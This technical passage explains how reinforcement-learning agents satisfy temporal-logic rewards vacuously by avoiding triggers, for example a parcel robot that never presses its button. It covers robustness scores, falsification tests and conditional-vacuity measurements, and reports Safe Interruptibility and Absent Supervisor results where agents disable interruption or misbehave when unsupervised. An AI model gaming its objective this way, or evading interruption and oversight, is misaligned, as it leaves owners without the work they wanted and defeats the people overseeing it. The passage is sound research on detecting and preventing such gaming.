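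The designer can set a minimum length in the formula itself by requiring a chain of 19 strong nexts in front of "true", which holds only on traces of at least 20 steps. The robot then can't end the episode at once, but it can still wait for 20 steps and then end it. It can also still use the weak-next loophole by ignoring an alarm on step 20 and stopping there. If the environment can end an episode before step 20, the robot may fail regardless of what it does.

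Replacing "always safe" with "safe until the goal" works better. Toro Icarte and colleagues exclude G ¬q and offer ¬q U p instead, which requires the agent to avoid q until it achieves p. On the depot floor, ¬crash U del is false until the robot delivers, so stopping early or waiting earns no reward. Under either the weak until or the weak view, the robot could again satisfy the task without delivering, because ¬crash W del holds on any trace without a crash.

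However, ¬crash U del prohibits crashing only until the delivery. Littman and colleagues show the effect in a small grid where an agent must avoid blue cells until it reaches red, and then go to green. The agent walks around a wall of blue cells to reach red, then straight through the wall to green.

The formula G ¬crash ∧ F del prohibits crashing throughout the trace, so the best policy is to deliver one parcel and stop immediately. That is what the owners want if there is only one parcel, but if ten are waiting, the robot would end its shift after the first.

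## Robustness scores that rise when the trigger is avoided

The rewards described so far depend on whether a formula or part of it is true. Other methods reward the agent according to the margin by which its behaviour satisfies or violates the formula. An agent that has never satisfied the formula can still learn from this margin, because the margin improves as the agent gets closer to satisfying it. With a response formula, however, the margin can also improve when the agent moves away from the trigger.

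### How signal temporal logic scores a run

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) describes quantities that vary over time, such as speed or distance. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators can have time windows. For example, F[0,5] φ means that φ holds at some point in the next five seconds. The *robustness score* ρ of a formula is a real number, calculated as follows:

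- A comparison such as "speed > 3" scores the speed minus 3.
- ¬φ scores −ρ(φ).
- "And" takes the minimum of the two scores, and "always" takes the minimum over time.
- "Or" takes the maximum of the two scores, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time.

A formula's robustness score ρ is positive when the formula is true and negative when it is false. The implication a → b is equivalent to ¬a ∨ b, so its score is max(−ρ(a), ρ(b)). This score can be high because b is true by a wide margin or because a is false by a wide margin.

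Suppose the parcel robot presses the button by coming within 1 m of it, and delivers by coming within 1 m of the counter, which is 10 m from the button. The score of req is 1 minus the robot's distance from the button in metres, and the score of del is 1 minus its distance from the counter. The table gives the score of G(req → F del) for five shifts.

| What the robot does | Score |
| --- | --- |
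| Stays 5 m from the button | 4 |
| Goes exactly to the button, then exactly to the counter | 1 |
| Goes exactly to the button, then stops 0.4 m from the counter | 0.6 |
| Goes exactly to the button, then gets no closer than 3 m to the counter | −1 |
| Stops 0.5 m from the button, then gets no closer than 3 m to the counter | −0.5 |

A perfect delivery scores 1 because the robot can't get closer than 0 m to the counter. Only the size of the depot limits the score for avoiding the button. Any robot that stays more than 2 m from the button scores higher than one that delivers perfectly.

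The last two rows show how the score misleads a learner early in training. If the robot in the fourth row gets within 2.5 m of the counter instead of 3 m, its score stays at −1. If it stops half a metre short of the button, its score rises to −0.5. The learner therefore improves its score by staying away from the button, not by getting half a metre closer to the counter.

The other clause, G ¬crash, can reduce this advantage because the whole formula's score is the smaller of the two clauses' scores. If ¬crash is scored by the distance to the nearest obstacle, an idle robot 5 m from the button but 0.5 m from a shelf scores 0.5. But an idle robot in open space keeps its advantage over one that has to drive past shelves to deliver.

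The starting position also affects the score, because "always" takes the minimum over time. If the robot starts 1.5 m from the button and drives away without delivering, it can't score more than 0.5. A robot that delivers perfectly after 95% of presses and scores −1 after the rest averages 0.9. So the robot should deliver for the higher average score, even though idling has the higher satisfaction probability.

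The choice of units can also reverse the ranking. If the designer measures the distance to the button in tens of metres, staying 5 m away scores only 0.4, while a perfect delivery still scores 1. The formula is true on the same shifts as before. A beginner that delivers after one press in ten would still average only about 0.01, so it would score higher by staying away.

### Time windows past the end of the signal

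A time window can extend past the end of the recorded signal. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which describes a software library for monitoring STL formulas, defines the score using only the part of the window that lies within the signal. If no part does, "eventually" takes the maximum of an empty set, which is −∞, and "always" takes the minimum of an empty set, which is +∞.

Suppose a shift lasts 60 seconds and a delivery must come between 5 and 10 seconds after each press, written G(req → F[5,10] del). A press at second 58 has a window from 63 to 68, which is empty because the shift has ended. The delivery part scores −∞, so the implication scores −ρ(req), and the robot can satisfy it only by not pressing. During the last five seconds, the formula therefore rewards only distance from the button.

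An "always" requirement has the opposite problem. Suppose the robot must keep the doorway clear between 5 and 10 seconds after each press, written G(req → G[5,10] clear). A press at second 58 now satisfies the implication with a score of +∞ and requires nothing more of the robot. This resembles the weak-next loophole at the last step of a finite trace.

A designer can avoid empty windows by ending the outer "always" early. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) does this for two requirements on a simulated car. The simulation lasts 30 seconds and the response takes 2.5 seconds, so the formulas cover triggers only up to second 27.5. Later triggers require no response. Li and colleagues made time windows optional in their logic, partly because a badly chosen window can make a feasible task impossible.

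### Vacuous test signals

Engineers who test cars and aircraft encountered the problem before most of the work on robustness rewards. In *falsification*, a program searches for inputs that make a simulated system violate its specification by trying to lower the robustness score, whereas a learning agent tries to raise it. A test can't show how the system responds to the trigger if the trigger never happens.

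Dokhanchi and colleagues call a signal *vacuous* if it satisfies a version of the formula stating that the trigger never happens. Their check covers only times when the trigger could affect the result. They applied it to test runs that the tool S-TaLiRo generated for a model of an automatic transmission.

| Requirement | Vacuous runs |
| --- | --- |
| No shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 s | 1,989 of 2,000 |
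| After a shift into first gear, no shift out of it for 2.5 s | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| If engine speed never exceeds 4,500 rpm, vehicle speed stays at or below 85 for the first 10 s | 97 of 307 |
| Vehicle speed reaches 80 within 10 s, and engine speed then stays at or below 4,500 rpm | 1,996 of 2,000 |

The formula for the last requirement, F[0,10](speed ≥ 80 → G[0,30] rpm ≤ 4,500), is also faulty, because the implication makes it true if the car is below 80 at any moment in the first ten seconds. The four remaining runs may therefore have satisfied it trivially too. The same paper describes a survey respondent who made a similar mistake and wrote a formula that is true of every possible signal.

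The paper also states a theorem that fails when an "or" is inside an "always". The theorem says that any signal satisfying a formula with an "or" also satisfies some version of the formula in which one proposition or negated proposition is replaced by false. If this were true, the thorough test from model checking would be useless on single signals. But a signal can satisfy the "or" through different parts at different times. The successful shift from the first section is a counterexample, since it satisfies the response formula but neither of its strengthenings.

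A search can also look for the trigger first. In *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017) tested this on an engine controller that must keep the air-fuel mixture accurate after a sudden change in throttle. Their method tries to produce the change in the first half of the run, which leaves time for the response, and then to violate the whole formula. They ran 50 searches of up to 100 tests each. Looking for the trigger first raised the number of searches that found a violation from 9 to 29 with simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method, but only from 7 to 9 with random sampling.

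Guaranteeing the trigger did not help by itself. When every test contained a throttle pulse that met the condition, only 4 of 50 searches succeeded. Dokhanchi and colleagues conclude that finding a bad response was the main difficulty in this benchmark.

### Separating inputs from outputs

*Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that must answer each request with a grant. A request or grant counts when its signal reaches 4. The request signal reaches 5 but the grant signal reaches only 1, which is 3 too low. The ordinary robustness score is −1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is to lower the request signal until there are no requests.

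Their remedy is to label signals as inputs or outputs and calculate two separate scores:

- *Output robustness* treats the inputs as fixed. A true comparison on an input scores +∞ and a false one −∞, so only the outputs contribute finite margins.
- *Input vacuity* scores every comparison on an output as 0. For a response formula, it is positive if no request occurs and 0 if one does.

In the example, output robustness is −3, the actual size of the miss. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate both measures on four signals, with a threshold of 3 and a five-second limit for the grant. The zeros in the last two rows follow from the definition.

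| Behaviour | Ordinary score | Output robustness | Input vacuity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request, strong grant | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No request | 1 | +∞ | 1 |
| Strong request, grant too weak | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Weak request, grant too weak | −1 | −2 | 0 |

A vacuous run doesn't always score highest. Here, the run without a request scores lower than the successful run because the request signal is only 1 below its threshold.

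Ferrère and colleagues also show that the choice of units can stall a search. Their engine specification limits the error in the air-fuel ratio after the accelerator pedal moves by more than 10 degrees. With the angle in degrees, searches using the ordinary score and output robustness found the same violation. They then expressed the angle in revolutions, which changes 10 degrees to 0.028 without changing the requirement. The ordinary score stayed at 0.028 for all 100 iterations because it came from the moments when the pedal was still. The search using output robustness found a violation after 88 iterations.

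On a larger model of a hydrogen fuel cell, a true-or-false input fixed the ordinary score at 0.5 whenever the requirement held. Output robustness varied more informatively, but neither search found a violation.

Output robustness would be a worse reward for the parcel robot if the designer labelled the button press as an input, because a robot that never presses would get +∞ instead of 4. If the press is labelled as an output, idling still scores 4. Output robustness suits a tester, who minimises the score and so moves away from vacuous runs, but a learner maximises it. Input vacuity is more useful because, with the press labelled as an input, it is 4 for the idle robot and 0 for any robot that presses. A designer could use it to withhold the reward from shifts without a press.

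### Changing how implications are scored

Another approach changes the scoring rules. Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, record truth and margin separately and multiply the margin of an implication's antecedent by a constant k. They aim to make the search trigger the antecedent before it works on the response.

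For a learner, a large k has the opposite effect. With k = 10, the implication scores 40 at each moment the idle robot is 5 m from the button. With k = 0.1, it scores 0.4, which weakens the incentive to stay away but doesn't remove it.

Their rules also replace the minimum in "and" and "always". Two true statements with margins x and y together score 1/(1/x + 1/y), so changing either margin changes the score. The parcel robot can therefore raise its score by moving away, even after a close start. In falsification tests, Eddeland and colleagues found that whether these rules worked better than the ordinary ones depended on the model and the specification.

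### Robustness rewards in reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues trained their toaster robot with a robustness reward. One clause of the formula is triggered when the gripper reaches the slot, and requires the gripper to be open from the next step onwards. An arm that stayed far from the slot would score well on this clause, but another clause requires the arm to reach the slot eventually. An arm that stays away scores negatively on that second clause, and therefore on the whole formula, because "and" takes the minimum. Li and colleagues also scaled the gripper measurements to match the others, so that no part of the formula would dominate. Their success therefore doesn't show that a robustness reward is safe when nothing requires the trigger.

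Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, give a reward at every step instead of one score for the whole episode. For a formula of the form G φ, each step's reward is the score of φ on the rest of a short slice of the run. In one test, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. They say agents trained with the usual hand-written reward let the cart drift slowly until time ran out. Their formula also required the cart to come almost to rest, and agents trained on it balanced the pole for longer early in training. The formula contains no implication, so this test couldn't reveal trigger avoidance.

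If the parcel robot received step-by-step rewards under the ordinary scoring rules, starting close to the button would no longer limit its score. The robot would gain 4 for each step spent 5 m from the button and 9 for each step spent 10 m away, whether or not it was at the counter. It would also lose reward for pressing the button near the end of a slice if it delivered the parcel in the next slice.

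*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) constructs policies that provably achieve the highest robustness score for a broad class of formulas in deterministic environments, but these policies can still score higher by avoiding the trigger. G(req → F del) belongs to this class if we rewrite it as "never press, or deliver and never press again, or keep delivering forever", which does not change the score. The score of an "or" is the highest score among its options, so if the robot can stay 5 m from the button, the optimal policy never presses.

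The method does fix another form of inactivity. If an agent can reach its goal from anywhere, waiting one more step never lowers the best achievable score, so an agent that chooses a highest-scoring action may wait forever. To prevent this, So and colleagues make the agent achieve the best score in the shortest time. That gets the robot to the counter if the formula requires a delivery, but not if staying away from the button scores higher.

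Their framework also allows propositions whose score depends only on whether they are true. If a true proposition scores 1 and a false one scores −1, a robot 5 m from the button scores the same as one 50 m away, and a robot that idles scores the same as one that delivers.

They also use the scores in a *safety filter*, a shield that enforces the whole specification. A robot already trained to deliver would gain nothing by moving further from the button under such a filter, but its incentive to deliver would have to come from that training.

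## Measuring vacuity in trained policies

A policy's satisfaction probability doesn't show whether the policy performs the required task or avoids the condition that triggers the requirement, regardless of the reward used to train it. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, September 2026) proposes three measurements that help distinguish these cases and applies them to agents trained in nine small environments.

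### Conditional vacuity

Model checkers ask whether a whole system still satisfies a formula after a stricter constant replaces one part of it. Bacchiani asks this about each trace. The *conditional vacuity* of a part ψ under a policy π is

V_ψ(π) = Pr(τ ⊨ φ′ | τ ⊨ φ),

where φ′ is the strengthening of φ for ψ. It is the share of satisfying traces on which ψ did no work.

The FrozenLake formula is F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset). The agent must reach the goal, avoid the holes and visit the reset square after any visit to the act square. If false replaces reset, the last clause becomes G ¬act, so the strengthening is F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act. Suppose a policy produces these 100 episodes:

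| What the agent does | Episodes | Formula | Strengthening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids act and reaches the goal | 50 | true | true |
| Enters act, then reset, then the goal | 30 | true | false |
| Enters act and reaches the goal without reset | 10 | false | false |
| Falls into a hole | 10 | false | false |

The formula is true in 80 episodes and the strengthening in 50 of those, so the conditional vacuity of reset is 50/80 = 0.625.

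Conditional vacuity is measured only over successful episodes, because otherwise a policy could look less vacuous by failing more often. If an agent falls into a hole in 90 of 100 episodes and avoids `act` in the other ten, the strengthening holds in only 10% of all episodes. But it holds in every successful episode, so the agent's conditional vacuity is 1.

The result depends on which proposition we replace. Replacing goal with false, or hole with true, makes the formula false on every trace, so neither can be vacuous. Bacchiani calls such parts *root-necessary*. Replacing act with true gives GF reset, which on a finite trace requires the agent to be on the reset square at the last step, so an agent that ends its episode at the goal fails it. In this formula, only replacing reset can show that the agent avoided the obligation.

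In the first section, a parcel robot that tossed a coin between idling and pressing had a satisfaction probability of 0.975. A more reliable robot that always pressed and delivered 97.5% of the time would have the same score, but its conditional vacuity for del would be 0, compared with 0.5/0.975 = 0.51 for the coin-tosser.

### The environmental floor

The *environmental floor* is the minimum discussed earlier, the lowest conditional vacuity of any policy that satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability η. For the parcel robot on the risky floor with η = 0.99, it was about 0.81. Subtracting the environmental floor from a policy's conditional vacuity gives the part the agent could have avoided.

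Conditional vacuity is a ratio, so a standard linear program can't minimise it directly. Bacchiani's method picks a value v and checks whether some policy satisfies the formula with probability at least η while the vacuous share stays at or below v. The constraints in this check are all linear because v is fixed. The method then halves the range of possible values of v and repeats.

For the parcel robot, the guess v = 0.7 requires 1 − q ≤ 0.7(1 − 0.05q), where q is the probability that it presses the button, so the robot must press on at least 31% of shifts. But a satisfaction probability of 0.99 allows it to press on at most 20%, so 0.7 is too low. The guess v = 0.9 requires it to press on about 10.5% of shifts, which is possible. Further guesses narrow the answer to about 0.81.

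### Comparing policies that score the same

The third measurement compares a learned policy with others that have similar scores. Bacchiani forms a matched set of learned policies whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of the policy's and whose task reward differs from the policy's by at most 5% of the range between the highest and lowest task rewards. The *matched-reference excess* is the policy's conditional vacuity minus the average for the rest of the set. If a policy has conditional vacuity 1 and its four matches have 1, 0, 0 and 0, its excess is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

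A positive excess means only that a policy is more vacuous than its matches. If every policy in the set avoids the trigger, they all have an excess of zero. So if the parcel robots that learned to idle were compared with each other, only their conditional vacuity and the floor would show the problem.

### The experiments

Bacchiani used environments small enough to calculate satisfaction probabilities, floors and optimal policies exactly. The agents learned by Q-learning with a table of values, and their state included the part of the formula still to satisfy. Bacchiani compared three rewards:

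- The task-only reward is the environment's own reward and ignores the formula.
- The sparse reward pays at the end of the episode if the trace satisfies the formula.
- The shaped reward adds intermediate payments based on what remains of the formula.

Most experiments used 50 random seeds for each reward. Training continued through increasing budgets until the agent was within 10⁻⁶ of the exact optimum. The largest standard budgets were 3,000 episodes for the shaped reward, 10,000 for the task reward and 50,000 for the sparse reward.

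Bacchiani sorts the results into six "regimes", each with its own advice for engineers. Five describe trained policies, and the sixth, ablation hazard, describes a planned experiment.

| Regime | What the measurements show | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched excess | Policies score the same, but vacuity depends on the training reward | Prefer the policy that exercises the clause, and test the trigger |
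| Invariance | Vacuity is the same under every reward, or the environment forces it | Don't credit the training |
| Attenuation | Vacuity varies between runs, but not clearly with the reward | Report the variation without attributing it to the reward |
| Reward–satisfaction trade-off | The policy with the most task reward doesn't satisfy the formula best | Reconcile the two objectives first |
| Learnability or stability split | A satisfying policy exists, but some rewards don't reliably find it | Change the training setup |
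| Ablation hazard | Retraining on a weakened formula would not be a valid test | Design another experiment |

### FrozenLake

FrozenLake is the only environment that produced a matched excess. Some paths through the act and reset squares are as good as the paths that avoid them, so the environmental floor for reset is 0. Bacchiani gives the mean excess for each reward. The map is deterministic, so a policy that follows one path has a conditional vacuity of either 0 or 1, and we can calculate from the means how many agents avoided the act square.

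| Reward | Mean excess | 95% interval | Avoided act (reconstructed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

These counts reproduce all three means to three decimal places if the matched set contains every satisfying policy. The count for the sparse reward agrees with Bacchiani's statement that 44 of the 50 excesses were positive. One agent trained on the task reward did not satisfy the formula, so its conditional vacuity is undefined.

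The counts are easier to interpret than the excesses. Within a shared matched set, the excesses add up to zero, so one group can be above average only if another is below average. The negative value for shaping could therefore mean that shaping reduced avoidance or that the sparse reward raised the average.

The agents trained on the task reward never received a reward for the formula, so they serve as a baseline. Of these, 57% avoided the act square, compared with 88% under the sparse reward, a difference of more than three standard errors. With shaping, 48% avoided it, which is less than one standard error below the baseline. This is good evidence that the sparse reward increased avoidance, but only weak evidence that shaping reduced it.

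The sparse reward, meant to teach agents to follow the formula, made them less likely to do what the reset clause describes. One possible reason is that early in training, when an agent acts mostly at random, an episode that passes through the act square earns nothing unless the agent also finds the reset square.

Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with different learning and exploration rates, and with SARSA, a learning algorithm that takes account of the agent's own exploratory actions. These checks make it less likely that one setting caused the result, but they all use the same map. That map includes act and reset squares that Bacchiani added to standard FrozenLake, and it offers equally good routes with and without them. The experiment shows that the choice of reward can affect vacuity in such a case, but not how common such cases are.

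### When every reward gave the same result

In Taxi, all 15 agents (five for each reward) avoided the maintenance warning. The conditional vacuity of visit_R in Bacchiani's added clause, G(maintenance_flag → F visit_R), was therefore 1 in every run.

Bacchiani classifies this as invariance and advises engineers not to credit the training. But either identical results or a high environmental floor is enough for that label, and the two are different situations. Suppose the parcel robot loses a little reward for each move on the safe floor. Every agent might then learn to idle, although the environmental floor is 0 because a robot that always delivers also satisfies the formula. The results would be the same in every run, but the owners could still fix the problem by changing the reward.

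A similar result holds for a prohibition in OfficeWorld. In this environment, which comes from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent fetches coffee and mail for an office and breaks any decoration it steps on. Bacchiani's formula includes the prohibition G ¬decoration. The map has a route around the decorations that adds no steps, so the agents avoided them under all three rewards.

Conditional vacuity can't detect that this prohibition made no difference. Replacing `decoration` with `true` turns the clause into `G false`, which no trace satisfies, so the measure is 0 for every policy. To find out whether a prohibition matters, we have to remove it and see whether the best policy changes.

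In the other OfficeWorld test, the agent chooses whether to collect coffee or mail first. All 300 policies satisfied the formula with probability 1 and earned the same task reward. The intervals for the excess included zero under every reward, so Bacchiani classifies the roughly even split between the two orders as attenuation. Vacuity is harmless here because an agent that collects the coffee first has no reason to collect it again after the mail.

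The Water Tank task from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) is a case of invariance without vacuity, because its dynamics force the controller to keep switching the valve. When the valve is open, one to two litres flow in each second and at most one litre flows out. The level therefore never falls while the valve is open and never rises while it is closed.

In Water Tank, the conditional vacuity of both switching clauses was 0 for agents trained with the sparse and shaped rewards. Water Tank is a better test of a realistic specification than FrozenLake because these clauses were already in the original formula. The best policy for the task reward received more of that reward but satisfied the formula less often, so Water Tank also has a trade-off between reward and satisfaction.

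### When some agents don't satisfy the formula

A vacuity measure only partly describes an agent that hasn't learned to satisfy the formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* uses two grid worlds where an agent has to visit coloured regions in order. One is 9 × 9 with bombs, and the other is 15 × 9 with a moving opponent.

| Grid | Task only | Sparse | Shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
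| 9 × 9 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15 × 9 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The table gives the number of seeds that produced a satisfying policy. Bacchiani extended training to a million episodes for the task reward and two million for the sparse reward, but neither succeeded. Shaping succeeded within its standard budget of at most 3,000 episodes.

Shaping helped a lot here, but the failure of the task reward may depend on the setup. In the original 9 × 9 experiment, a Q-learning agent without a shield reached the same maximum reward as the shielded one, although it broke safety rules during training. The unshielded agent could update several actions at once, and its reward included a penalty for violations.

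Bacchiani also changed what the formulas require. The original rule for the 15 × 9 grid forbade crashing into a wall or the opponent, and Bacchiani added G(enemy_near → F enemy_far). The original bomb rule forbade staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Bacchiani's clause, G(bomb_streak_3 → X ¬bomb_contact), applies only after a streak of three. If that means three consecutive steps on a bomb, the agent has already broken the original rule by the time the clause applies.

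The last three environments come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small tests of unsafe behaviour. In these, the agent can earn a higher reward by doing something the designer doesn't want, or can lose a larger reward by pursuing a small one.

In Safe Interruptibility, the agent has to pass through a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped until the episode ends, unless it presses a button that disables the interruption. Bacchiani's formula is F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed. An agent that doesn't press the button reaches the goal only half the time, so the highest possible satisfaction probability is 0.5. All 50 agents trained on the sparse reward and all 50 trained on the shaped reward achieved this maximum. With the task reward, 47 of 50 agents pressed the button and had a satisfaction probability of 0.

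This formula doesn't quite express the original aim. Leike and colleagues want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, but F goal counts every interrupted episode as a failure. If the agent could avoid interruption without using the button, doing so would raise its satisfaction probability.

In Absent Supervisor, the short path to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and only then does the agent lose 30 points for stepping on the tile. The designers want the agent to take the long path every time. Bacchiani's formula is F goal ∧ G(supervisor_absent → ¬punishment). For the second clause to have any effect, "punishment" has to mean stepping on the tile, even when the agent loses no points.

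All 50 agents trained on the task reward and all 50 trained on the sparse reward had a satisfaction probability of 0.5, the value an agent would get by taking the short path whenever the supervisor was absent. All 50 trained with shaping reached 1. Bacchiani calls this a learnability split, which fits the sparse reward, since taking the long path would always have earned it. The result for the task reward looks more like a trade-off. Each step in the original environment subtracts one point, so taking the short path when the supervisor is absent earns more task reward.

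In Whisky and Gold, the agent gets 5 points for drinking whisky on the way to gold worth 50, but drinking makes its later actions unreliable. Bacchiani's formula requires it to reach the gold without drinking. The policy with the highest task reward also does this, but only 27 of 50 agents trained on the task reward learned it within the standard training budget, compared with all 50 under each of the other rewards. A larger training budget fixed the problem, so the cause was slow learning.

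The dynamics and rewards of these six published environments were not designed to produce vacuity, and none produced a matched excess. The results are better evidence that rewards affect whether an agent learns to satisfy a formula than that they affect how it satisfies the formula.

### Why retraining on a weaker formula can mislead

To test whether a clause affected what an agent learned, an engineer might weaken or remove the clause, train a new agent and compare the two policies. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can be misleading.

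Suppose every trace that satisfies φ_strong also satisfies φ_weak, and some policy π satisfies φ_strong with probability 1. Then π is optimal for both formulas, under both the sparse and the shaped reward. The proof has three steps:

1. Every trace that π produces satisfies φ_strong, apart from a set of probability 0, so it also satisfies φ_weak. The policy therefore has satisfaction probability 1 for both formulas.
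2. The sparse reward pays a fixed amount R if the trace satisfies the formula. The policy π always earns R on both formulas, so it is optimal for both.
3. At each step, the shaped reward adds Φ(t+1, s_{t+1}) − Φ(t, s_t), where Φ assigns a number to each time and state. Over an episode of H steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave Φ(H, s_H) − Φ(0, s_0). The policy doesn't affect the starting term. The final term is a if the trace satisfies the formula and a smaller number b if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore c + (R + a − b) Pr(π ⊨ φ), where c is the same for every policy. This rises with the satisfaction probability, so π is again optimal for both formulas.

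Suppose the parcel robot's owners train one robot on the full parcel formula and another on G ¬crash alone. On the safe floor, the first robot learns to deliver and the second learns to idle. Delivering and idling are both optimal for both formulas, and other random seeds might have reversed the result, so the difference doesn't show that the response clause caused the deliveries. If both robots had idled, that wouldn't show that the clause was irrelevant either.

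Bacchiani concludes that a difference between the two policies may only reflect how the algorithm chose between equally good options. This is a strong objection to comparing single runs. But if 50 robots trained on the full formula delivered and 50 trained on the weaker one idled, changing the formula would have changed the outcome, even though both policies were optimal for both formulas. Bacchiani's own FrozenLake result shows this kind of effect from a change in the reward. Such effects are real, but the theorem gives us a reason to doubt that they would carry over to another algorithm.

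The theorem also doesn't apply if no policy can satisfy the stronger formula with certainty. Suppose customers press the button on half of all shifts and the floor is risky. Under G ¬crash alone, an idle robot scores 1 and a robot that serves every customer scores 0.99. Under the full formula, the idle robot scores 0.5 and the serving robot scores 0.975. The clause changes which policy is best, so retraining without it would be informative.

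### How often weakening a formula gives a valid test

Before retraining, Bacchiani checks whether the weakened formula is a sensible comparison. One problem is a *collision*, in which weakening two different parts gives the same formula. In the FrozenLake formula, replacing either act with false or reset with true makes the last clause true everywhere. Both changes leave F goal ∧ G ¬hole, so retraining on that formula can't show which proposition mattered. The weakened formula may also be equivalent to the original in the given environment. For example, removing G ¬crash changes nothing in a depot where crashes are impossible.

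Bacchiani applied the checks that need only the formula to 173 published specifications, without training any agents. Of these, 149 came from DeepLTL, Jackermeier and Abate's method for following LTL instructions, and 24 from *Reward Machines*. Together they contain 4,526 occurrences of formula parts, of which 3,482 had collisions and 1,297 were root-necessary. At least 884 had both problems. Only 631 (14%) passed every check, none of them in the three files of DeepLTL formulas.

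This means that automatically weakening one part at a time rarely gives a clean experiment, not that 86% of these occurrences are faulty or that agents would satisfy the formulas vacuously. Collisions matter less to a designer who wants to test a whole clause. For example, retraining on F goal ∧ G ¬hole can't separate act from reset, but it removes the obligation that connects them.

None of the weakened formulas in Bacchiani's own environments passed all the checks. To show that the influence of training can still be measured, Bacchiani trained FrozenLake agents on two incompatible objectives, one requiring a visit to the act square and one prohibiting it. Both were achievable with the same task reward, and neither implied the other, so the theorem did not apply.

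With 50 seeds for each objective, every agent learned to satisfy the objective it was given. Bacchiani compared where the two groups of agents went in the environment using squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The distance was 0.618, far above the threshold of 0.026 expected from differences between seeds (p = 0.0005). This confirms that the method can detect a large effect. The result is unsurprising because one objective requires entering the act square and the other requires staying out of it. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary clause influences training.

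### Estimating vacuity from sampled episodes

Exact calculation isn't possible for most agents trained with deep reinforcement learning, which use neural networks and often act in environments with too many states to list. Conditional vacuity is the easiest of the three measurements to estimate. An engineer can run the policy many times, keep the traces that satisfy the formula, and count how many also satisfy the strengthening. Checking each trace takes little computation. Dokhanchi and colleagues report that their similar check takes time proportional to the number of implications, the size of the formula and the length of the signal.

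According to *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, ln(2/δ)/(2e²) independent paths are enough to estimate a probability to within e with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 paths are enough. Conditional vacuity uses only satisfying traces, so an agent that satisfies the task formula in 10% of episodes would need about 7,400 episodes to produce 738 of them.

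The engineer has to choose the sample size in advance. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that several existing methods check their confidence intervals repeatedly and stop when the result looks precise enough. This invalidates the stated confidence, because the data influence when sampling stops. They instead use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that remains valid however long sampling continues. Their tool needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method.

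Matched comparisons require more episodes. To check whether two policies have satisfaction probabilities within 0.02 of each other, we might want to estimate each to within 0.01. The formula then gives 18,445 episodes per policy, or about 2.8 million for 150 policies. This is a worst-case figure, and better statistical methods could reduce it. Bacchiani suggests matching policies by how similar summaries of their behaviour are, but someone would have to choose what the summaries include.

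The number of training runs may be a bigger obstacle. Deep learning papers often use only a few seeds, and vacuity can differ completely from one seed to the next. With five seeds per reward, the FrozenLake difference of 0.31 between the sparse and task rewards would have a standard error of about 0.26. Running more episodes with the same five policies would not help, because the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

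The environmental floor is the hardest to estimate because it is a minimum over all policies, including ones nobody has trained. If a search finds a policy with a high satisfaction probability and low vacuity, the floor is no higher than that policy's vacuity. A failed search does not prove that the floor is high, since the search may have been poor.

Statistical model checking can sometimes bound what the best policy could achieve. Kueffner and colleagues do this for the probability of reaching a goal in a finite environment with unknown transition probabilities. Tasks with a fixed time limit are easier, because the bounded path length limits the error. Without a time limit, guarantees are impossible in general unless we know which transitions can occur or how small their probabilities can be. Kueffner and colleagues also report that DQL, an earlier learning-based method, needs an astronomical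 number of samples even on toy examples.

An engineer could first find p*, the highest probability of satisfying the formula non-vacuously, which is easier to compute. In FrozenLake, non-vacuous satisfaction means reaching the goal safely after visiting both act and reset. A policy that achieves p* has a conditional vacuity of at most 1 − p*. If p* is 0.95 and the owners require a satisfaction probability η of 0.95 or less, the floor is therefore at most 0.05. If η exceeds p*, the floor is at least 1 − p*/η, but it may be much higher. For the parcel robot with η = 0.99, this bound is only 0.04, while the exact floor is 0.81.

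These estimates don't show how an agent would respond to a trigger it never meets. If a trigger is absent from all 738 satisfying traces, its true rate among such traces could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves that testing such responses can take many queries, even when the tester can choose which states to examine. In its example, M possible policies all earn the same reward, and each behaves unusually on a different one of M branches. With 1,000 branches, a tester needs at least 899 queries to identify the policy with 90% probability.

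The difficulty of telling equally good policies apart depends on how much each query reveals. Shihab and colleagues stress that even a large number of them can be easy to tell apart if one query distinguishes many. The parcel formula has only one trigger, so the robot's owners can test it by starting the robot with the button already pressed. A formula with hundreds of rare triggers would need many more such tests.

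## Formula patterns that require the intended work

Starting the robot with its button already pressed shows whether it can deliver, but doesn't make it press the button on an ordinary shift. To make it do so, the owners can change the formula before training so that a shift spent in the dock no longer satisfies it.

### Eight versions of the parcel formula

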